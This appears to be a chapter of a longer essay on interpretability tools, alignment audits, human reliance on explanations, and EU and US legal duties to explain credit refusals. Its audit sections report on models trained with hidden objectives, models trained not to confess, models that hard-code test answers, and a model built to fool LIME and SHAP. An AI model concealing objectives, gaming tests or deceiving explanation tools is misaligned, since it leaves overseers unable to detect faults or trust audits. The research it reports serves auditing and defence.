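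Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded. The three could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The result is therefore encouraging for audits but is weaker evidence of what tools can extract from a finished model. A court could order a lender to hand over its training data, but that data might contain nothing like the Oxford documents, which described the fault almost explicitly.

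Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents that could start afresh each time. An agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had also used this model while developing the agents.

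Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, and failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The autoencoder may have been largely an indirect way to search the training data.

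### The same audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 to test whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, would work without that help. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original experiment. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models, not just notice that the model kept adding chocolate to recipes.

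In some tests, the agent could use the tools and talk to the model but could not search its training data. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15 per cent of the time in these tests, while agents without one won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the answer and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

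This is the best evidence so far that a tool can find a hidden motive in a finished language model when the investigator can't consult the training data. The descriptions helped agents connect the odd habits to a common cause, although they didn't significantly increase the number of habits agents found. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate habit, but not the reward-model bias behind them. It did not reliably improve the success rate, whether or not agents had the training data.

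There are several reasons for caution. The agents still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the general idea, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers also added a clause to the marking scheme that gave agents credit for evidence from the model's activations, because the 2025 scheme had undervalued it. That seems fair, and they checked the automatic grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand, but the change favours the kind of evidence their tool produces.

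Access to the training data could make the autoencoder unnecessary. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the autoencoder didn't help them further. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

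### Questioning the model

All these audits concerned a single model, and a tool that works for one planted fault may be useless for another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and praising Anthropic researchers' work whatever its quality. They trained each model either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it, and then trained it not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

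An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts in plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
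| Many prompts that fix the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools prompt the model in unusual formats rather than looking inside it. In these formats, the model may reveal things it has learned to hide in conversation. The tools also rely on a helper model to write a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same formats did no better than ordinary chat.

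The five internal tools, which read or altered activations and included sparse autoencoders, helped mainly on the easiest models. These models had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On them, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with an internal tool. On models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the average success rate by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

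An agent can fail to use the right clue even when a tool finds it. In models that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Other tools misled the agents. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these. The agents ran on Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might well get more out of the same tools.

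Internal tools sometimes helped. On one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. But it found the behaviour in 15 attempts with each of two of the prompting tools. The benchmark came out before natural language autoencoders, so it didn't test them.

### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on one narrow thing tends to leave traces everywhere. For example, one successful method for finding the secret word a model has been trained to conceal is to read which concepts are active just as the model begins its answer and pick out any unrelated to the conversation. A fault that arises in ordinary training may leave no such stray concept. If a lender's model marks people down for their postcode, the postcode is already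 in the application, so a tool that reports "postcode" only repeats part of the model's input.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran open models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out answers that seemed odd. An AI agent then edited the prompts behind those answers and ran the models again to see which edits made the behaviour more or less common.

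In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function adds the two numbers in such a way that randomNum(10, 2) returns a value from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, treating "max" as a real maximum. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had misled it.

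These experiments provided known answers about faults that had arisen by themselves. The researchers wrote many claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how likely each claim was to be true. In one condition it saw only the conversation, and in the others it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations.

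None of the tools helped. The researchers tested 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, giving Opus a tool changed its score on the Gemma claims by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. The tools didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google either.

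The predictor did use the tools' output. For the randomNum mistake, the natural language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus reach the right answer. In other cases, the output missed the relevant fact or pointed to the wrong answer, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included the causal link between them for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where there was one.

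Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether the autoencoder had been necessary for the earlier discoveries made with it. They took four published cases, including the early Claude model that answered English messages in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models that could not have read about the cases, and each model made five guesses at the cause in each of ten runs. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. This is a fair challenge, although a helpful description is easier to write once the cause is known, and an investigator would still have had to find out which guess was right.

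The study tested only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could intervene in the model could have run something close to the real experiment. Its results therefore don't count against methods that intervene, such as swapping Texas for California and watching the answer change. The study also covered mostly simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that a more sophisticated act, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave a clearer representation for a tool to find. They still think that claims about causes based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence".

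This matters less to the refused applicant, because whoever holds the model can test directly whether a suspected factor caused the refusal. A full investigation in the study cost one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model. The tools would be most valuable where no clean experiment exists, but as Šekrst and Geld objected, nobody can check the tools' results in those cases.

### What a failed search proves

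If an audit finds a fault, the auditor can usually confirm it by experiment, and how often the tool misses other faults then matters little. An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because its value depends on how likely it was to find a fault if one existed.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects real objectives 15 per cent of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6 per cent. With a detection rate of 58 per cent, like that of the best tool in AuditBench, it falls to 4.5 per cent. Twenty independent audits that each had the 15 per cent rate and found nothing would bring it below half a per cent, but repeated audits with the same tools are not independent, because they miss the same things. In AuditBench, agents with chat alone rarely noticed that a model was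 favouring Anthropic researchers, and none of the internal tools helped. A different method, making the model write the user's next message, exposed the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

Those detection rates also come from planted faults. Nobody knows the rate for faults that arise on their own, and the results for natural behaviour suggest it could be lower. A developer who reports that an audit found nothing should therefore also report what the same audit found in models with known faults.

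Tests also need models without faults, because an auditor who condemned every model would never miss a faulty one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared both harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was an easy version of the task. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the rate of false alarms well, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear two a quarter of the time.

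### Do people judge better with explanations?

Even a correct explanation is useful only if it helps somebody decide better. Researchers often measure whether an explanation makes people trust a system more, but more trust isn't always an improvement. People decide better if they follow the system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

An average can hide the difference. Suppose a system's yes-or-no diagnoses are right in 80 cases out of 100. A doctor who follows it 70 per cent of the time, without being able to tell good advice from bad, is right in 62 cases. If explanations persuade her to follow it 90 per cent of the time, she is right in 74. Her accuracy has risen by 12 points although her judgement is no better, and when the system is wrong she now catches the error 10 per cent of the time instead of 30.

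An experiment that includes only correct advice can't detect that harm, because anything that makes people more likely to follow the advice also makes them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it has this limitation.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did include wrong advice. Over four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The apartments and predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

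These people saw the model's actual formula, which is as faithful as an explanation can be, rather than a post-hoc explanation. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-fact formula were much better than the others at anticipating the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model, although they would have done better on average by accepting the model's figure.

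The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result. For another odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with a model.

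People's confidence in a model was a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-fact formula's predictions. But their estimates were no closer to the model's. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

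The evidence from medicine is similar but more limited. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI system's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with the map added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant and equals about seven of the 875 readings. Because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, practice could explain part of either gain.

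Other studies in the review measured opinions. In a survey of 97 clinicians, most rated saliency maps as easy to understand and trustworthy, but a survey can't show whether the maps would improve their diagnoses. In an experiment with 118 people who weren't medical experts, counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. That is a good reason to prefer counterfactuals when writing to a refused loan applicant, but much weaker evidence that they would help a loan officer catch more of the network's mistakes.

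Explanations don't have to make people worse at catching mistakes. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate all the prices before seeing the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected its errors better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, and they overlooked the bathrooms. If lending works the same way, a loan officer should form a view of an application before seeing the network's score, and the system should flag any applicant unlike the people in its training data.

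## Would an after-the-fact explanation satisfy the law?

An accurate after-the-fact explanation can meet some legal duties, including American lenders' duty to tell people why they were refused credit. It can't by itself meet a judge's or official's duty to justify a decision, because someone can describe exactly what a machine did without giving a good reason for the result.

### Three worries and their remedies

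Chesterman worries that opaque systems lead to worse decisions, hide discrimination and make some decisions illegitimate. Chesterman proposes a different remedy for each of these problems.

He recommends more thorough testing to address poor decisions. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because clinical trials show that the drugs are effective, and he thinks some machine decisions deserve the same tolerance. The lender's expert has already done much of this testing by running the network on 10,000 past loans.

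A partial explanation can be enough for an audit to uncover hidden discrimination. When auditors examined one résumé-screening program, they found that its two best predictors of success in the job were being called Jared and having played lacrosse at school. They didn't need to understand the rest of the program to see the problem. Discrimination can also be easier to detect in a program than in a person. An employer who prefers men is unlikely to admit it and may not even be aware of it, but an auditor can change an applicant's sex in the data and run the program again.

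The third worry is that some decisions, above all those of courts and public authorities, need public reasons no matter how accurate they are. Neither testing nor a partial explanation meets this need, because the person affected is entitled to an account of the actual decision. Chesterman suggests that officials who can't explain a decision are sometimes in much the same position as officials who handed it to someone else without permission.

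A private lender doesn't usually owe its customers reasons of the third kind. But legislators in Europe and the United States have given people a right to know something about why a lender refused them, and the requirements differ between the two.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Chesterman wrote in 2020, lawyers still disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. A group of European data protection regulators seemed to think it covered general information about a system but not the reasons for a particular decision.

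The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a broader view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

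The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse its owner from explaining it. A lender therefore can't satisfy the duty by sending an applicant its model's weights, and it still owes an explanation even if nobody understands them.

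In effect, the court requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. The phrase "actually applied" rules out poor post-hoc explanations, which give only a plausible account of how such a system might have reached its result.

The judgment also suggests that a company might comply by telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The Vienna court could find that enough in CK's case. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed with the GDPR in mind. For example, the refused applicant might learn that her score would have risen from 0.41 to 0.50 if she had owed £6,000 less.

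There is some tension here, because a statement about £6,000 of debt describes neither a procedure nor a principle. The CJEU also left the Vienna court to decide whether such information would be enough for CK. The ruling is therefore encouraging for counterfactuals but does not endorse them in general. A single counterfactual that omits the most important factor might well be insufficient.

A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation just because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases.

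An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a year's worth of other people's scores so she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not adopt this list. The list would suit a traditional scorecard, which awards a set number of points for each fact about an applicant. The lender's network has no set points to disclose, because the effect of each fact depends on the others.

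The GDPR's protections apply mainly to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. Having an employee approve each result does not necessarily exempt a company from them. Guidance from the European regulators treats token human involvement as no involvement. The CJEU had also already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

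### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, companies that build these systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must cover topics such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output.

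Under Article 86, someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that made the decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it covers some cases that the GDPR may miss. However, it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

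Neither article clearly requires anyone to explain how a network works internally. A bank could accurately describe the system's role by telling the applicant that the system refuses everyone who scores below 0.50. It is less certain whether "the main elements of the decision" include the reasons for her score of 0.41, and if they don't, the right is of little use in the cases where it matters most.

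The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13 and 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, on which the Article 86 right depends. The GDPR gives a refused applicant a firmer basis for a claim.

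### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. It must name the main factors that actually counted against her, even if she can't see how one of them, such as the age of her car, relates to repaying a loan.

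However, lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted. They need only a short, correct list of causes, which makes the American duty narrower than the European one and much easier to meet with a post-hoc tool.

Even for a simple scorecard, though, there may be more than one correct list. The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose between several methods of selecting the main reasons. One method compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 95 and an applicant scores 70:

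| Factor | Applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 95 | 110 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost the most points on her debts (15). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on her payment history (20). Both answers are true, even though the scorecard is fully transparent. SHAP's results also depend on a baseline, so two tools that give different main reasons for a refusal may both be legally acceptable, but a tool that cites a factor that made no difference is not acceptable.

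The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own methods.

In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Lenders could still use a tool like SHAP if they could show that the reasons it gave were right.

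Under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general reasons, such as a policy of issuing guidance only where it reduces the burden on companies, and does not dispute anything in the circular. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In April 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed the circular as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

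In the one report of a replacement, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Andrew Liput (2026), who runs a risk-management company, writes that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" on May 5, 2026, with much the same message. This may be a mix-up, because the number and content are so close to those of the 2022 circular.

The withdrawal did not change the law, because the circular only interpreted it. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, and the official commentary still requires those reasons to reflect the factors the lender actually considered. The agency is now less likely to enforce these rules, since it also announced that it was cutting back on enforcement, but other regulators have overlapping powers and applicants can sue.

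A second change could make explanations more important. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the regulation has not recognised the "effects test" since July 21, 2026. Under that test, a neutral-looking rule could count as discrimination if it harmed one group much more than others. Intentional discrimination is still illegal. Figures showing that a network refuses more people from one ethnic group therefore count for less under Regulation B than they used to, so evidence about why it refuses them matters more.

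PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for such characteristics. But even a perfect explanation of the network may not settle a case that depends on intent. An expert could prove that the network estimates ethnicity from postcodes without showing that anybody at the lender wanted it to, because training set the weights and nobody chose them.

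### Can the tools find the right reasons?

Researchers can test the question the CFPB's footnote raised. In 2022, the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford's Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess evaluated explanation tools on consumer lending models. They tested products from seven companies as well as freely available tools. Some tools reliably identified the factors behind individual refusals, as a lender must do in its notices. No tool performed best on every task, and the results also depended on how people used them.

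This is evidence that some post-hoc tools can supply lawful reasons. It also means that a lender can't assume notices based on a well-known tool will be accurate, and has to test the tool on its own model.

A lender can test such an explanation by running the model again. Suppose a tool names four facts as the reasons for the applicant's score of 0.41. The lender changes those facts to values typical of approved applicants, and the score rises to 0.56. Changing four facts chosen at random raises it only to 0.43 on average, so the tool has found facts that matter. But if changing a different four raises the score to 0.63, the tool has probably missed something important, and the lender may have broken the rule against leaving out a main reason.

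This check doesn't require understanding the network's internal workings, so natural opacity need not stop a lender from validating its reasons. The footnote was perhaps too pessimistic about this. But the check has the usual limits of querying a model. Some altered applicants will be unrealistic, and 200 facts allow about 65 million sets of four, too many to try.

### When the lender writes the explanation

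In 2022, Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued that post-hoc explanations fail when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. An engineer debugging her own model has good reason to look for the truth, but a lender that might be sued has a reason to prefer whichever explanation looks best, and may not want to check whether it is accurate even if it can.

The lender can also choose among several explanations, because different tools, baselines and settings can give different answers without any of them being false. Since no single explanation is the correct one, an outsider can't easily show that the lender should have chosen another. Suppose the applicant would have got the loan with £6,000 less debt, with £4,000 more income or with a different postcode. If the lender tells her only about the debt, she gets a true explanation that she can understand, but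 she doesn't learn that her postcode made a difference, which is the one fact that might have led her to consult a lawyer.

CK's case suggests that this concern arises in practice. The credit agency's explanation appeared to contradict the assessment that had lost her the contract, and she learned what she was entitled to know only after years of litigation.

An owner could go further and build a model to deceive the tools, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020. They trained a detector to recognise the altered, often unrealistic cases that LIME and SHAP feed to a model. Their system decided real cases by race or gender alone, but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector flagged an altered case. The tools then often reported the harmless rule, though LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

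Most of these problems would be smaller if a neutral auditor with the weights, the code and the training data took the lender's place. She would probably notice the detector in the code. She could also choose her own tools and baselines, report how much the results vary, and ask the question that the lender avoided by changing only the postcode.

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are either redundant or untestable when the parties' interests conflict. If an auditor can run the lender's model, she can test its behaviour directly and doesn't need an explanation from the lender. Otherwise, she has no way to check the explanation.

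The second half of this dilemma is convincing, but the first goes too far. An auditor still has to decide what to test, and explanations can help with that. An explanation can also be useful because it commits the lender to a claim, which the auditor can check by running the model.

Even with a neutral auditor, two circuits can fit the same network equally well, and an honest auditor can overlook a problem she didn't think to look for. Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest on the question of who should control the tools. It supports the CJEU's decision to let regulators and courts see material that a company wants to keep secret, and it gives an applicant good reason to distrust an explanation that nobody independent has checked.

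### Judges are black boxes too

Perhaps this is a stricter standard than anyone applies to people. Chesterman recounts that during Loomis's appeal, Wisconsin's lawyer said "we don't know what's going on in a judge's head" and called that a black box too.

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics apply a double standard, since nobody expects a judge to describe the activity of her neurons. People accept explanations in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues thought explanations of machines should generally be given at the same level.

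Evidence from psychology supports part of their case. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. The experiment resembles the tests in which researchers plant hints for language models, and people did badly at it.

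*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), an article by the law firm Debevoise, applies the argument to lending. A loan officer who refuses an application may not know how much her view of the economy influenced her decision, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side income would last. The firm distinguishes "model explainability", an account of how every factor combined to produce the output, from "rationale explainability", which identifies the factors that mattered most. It argues that American lending law requires only rationale explainability, and that we can't reasonably expect more than that from people.

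Debevoise is right about the law, and the comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands an explanation of every weight. But the firm illustrates its argument with a machine that can report the two factors that mattered most in its decision. Finding those factors is the hard part with a neural network, and the firm itself warns that the explanation a language model generates for its own decisions will almost certainly be inaccurate.

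People and machines also differ in ways that affect how much explanation we should require for their decisions. A lawyer can question a loan officer under oath about a refusal and about how she treated similar applicants. Odd patterns in one officer's decisions affect the people she deals with, but odd patterns in a network's decisions may affect everyone who applies. On the other hand, an investigator can rerun a network on the same application with one fact changed in a fraction of a second. Nobody can run that test on the officer, because it would mean putting her back in the same state of mind.

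### Causes and justifications

The comparison with judges also conflates two meanings of "reason". A reason can be a cause, which made a difference to the decision, or a justification, which supports it. Position influenced the shoppers' choices without justifying them. A shopper who praised the fine knit would have been giving a justification that had no effect on the choice.

A judge's written reasons are mainly a justification. On appeal, other judges examine whether the law and the evidence support the result, and they can overturn it if the reasoning is bad. They don't usually ask what went on in the first judge's head. Publishing her reasons also lets the public inspect a judge's argument and commits her to it, since lawyers in later cases will expect her to apply the same reasons again. The remark about the black box therefore leaves out much of what makes a court's decision legitimate.

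By this standard, the problem in *Loomis* was that the trial judge cited a COMPAS score he couldn't defend, not that COMPAS had hidden causes. He knew no more than Loomis did about how the program had reached the score. If he thought such scores were accurate on average, he could give only that general reason for relying on this one.

The law sometimes looks behind a justification to the real cause. An employer who dismisses a woman because of her sex can't escape liability by pointing to a genuine flaw in her work that had nothing to do with the dismissal. In 2019, the US Supreme Court refused to accept the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it after making the decision. A public body that lets a network decide and then has somebody write a respectable argument for the result would invite the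 same objection, and language models make such arguments very easy to produce.

At best, post-hoc tools can reveal what caused a decision. That suits lending notices, which must name the factors the lender actually considered, and discrimination investigations, but not decisions that need a justification. Suppose a public housing office uses a network to rank applicants, and an expert proves that it ranked a family lower because they had moved three times in five years. That explanation is faithful and intelligible, but it doesn't justify making people who move often wait longer for a home, which only the office can do.

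The explanation would help the office do that. An official who knows about the moves can decide whether they ought to count, then defend the ranking in public or change it. This works only if she really reconsiders the case. The European regulators' guidance requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and access to all the relevant data. In the United States, PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado has adopted rules on automated decisions that specify when a company may refuse a request for human review.

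Reviewers have self-interested reasons to accept a model's output. In a survey Chesterman cites, many Canadian lawyers and judges favoured risk-assessment tools partly because the tools protected them from blame, even though they didn't consider the tools especially reliable. An official who approves a ranking for that reason has not justified it, even if she fully understands what caused it.

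## When is it better to change the model, or to rely on testing?

A lender that can't explain its network could replace it with a model that people can follow, or keep it and show through testing that it makes good decisions. Replacement is usually better when decisions rest on a table of meaningful facts, as lending decisions do. Testing suits tasks like reading medical scans, where complex networks do best and doctors can often find out later whether a reading was right. Neither works well for a general-purpose assistant.

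### Rule lists and scorecards

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can follow the computation itself. Rudin gives the example of a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS chose these rules from data by minimising

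share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ, the penalty for each rule, is 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer questionnaires also create more chances for typing errors. If people mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

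An additive model scores each fact separately and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that shows how one fact affects the score. The curve for age, for example, can fall steeply through a person's twenties and then level off.

The simplest additive models are scorecards with whole-number points. One of Rudin's predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for arrests under local ordinances and one for being 18 to 24 on release. It takes away a point for being 40 or older. The total corresponds to a risk:

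| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The percentages follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)). A man released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, so his risk is 73.1 per cent. At 30 he would score 1 (50 per cent), and at 45 he would score 0 (26.9 per cent). He can work this out himself, and a judge can see that the card ignores how serious his latest offence was and consider that separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that.

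### Do readable models predict as well?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. She finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complicated models when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table.

Some of her best evidence comes from lending. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released data on loan applicants for a 2018 competition to explain black-box models, whose organisers thought that no readable model could match them. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several models on these data:

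| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees voting) | 69.7% |
| Single decision tree with seven end points | about 72% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (each correcting the last) | 72.3% |
| Additive model using 11 facts | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

Most of these figures varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the ranking means little. But the neural network clearly had no advantage that would justify its opacity.

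Additive models have also done well elsewhere. Microsoft's Explainable Boosting Machine builds each curve from small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of facts. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) report scores for it and for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.928 to XGBoost's 0.927 at predicting income and 0.898 to 0.851 for heart disease, and both scored 0.981 for card fraud.

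The explanation may be that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that perform nearly as well as the best one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set will include some simple models.

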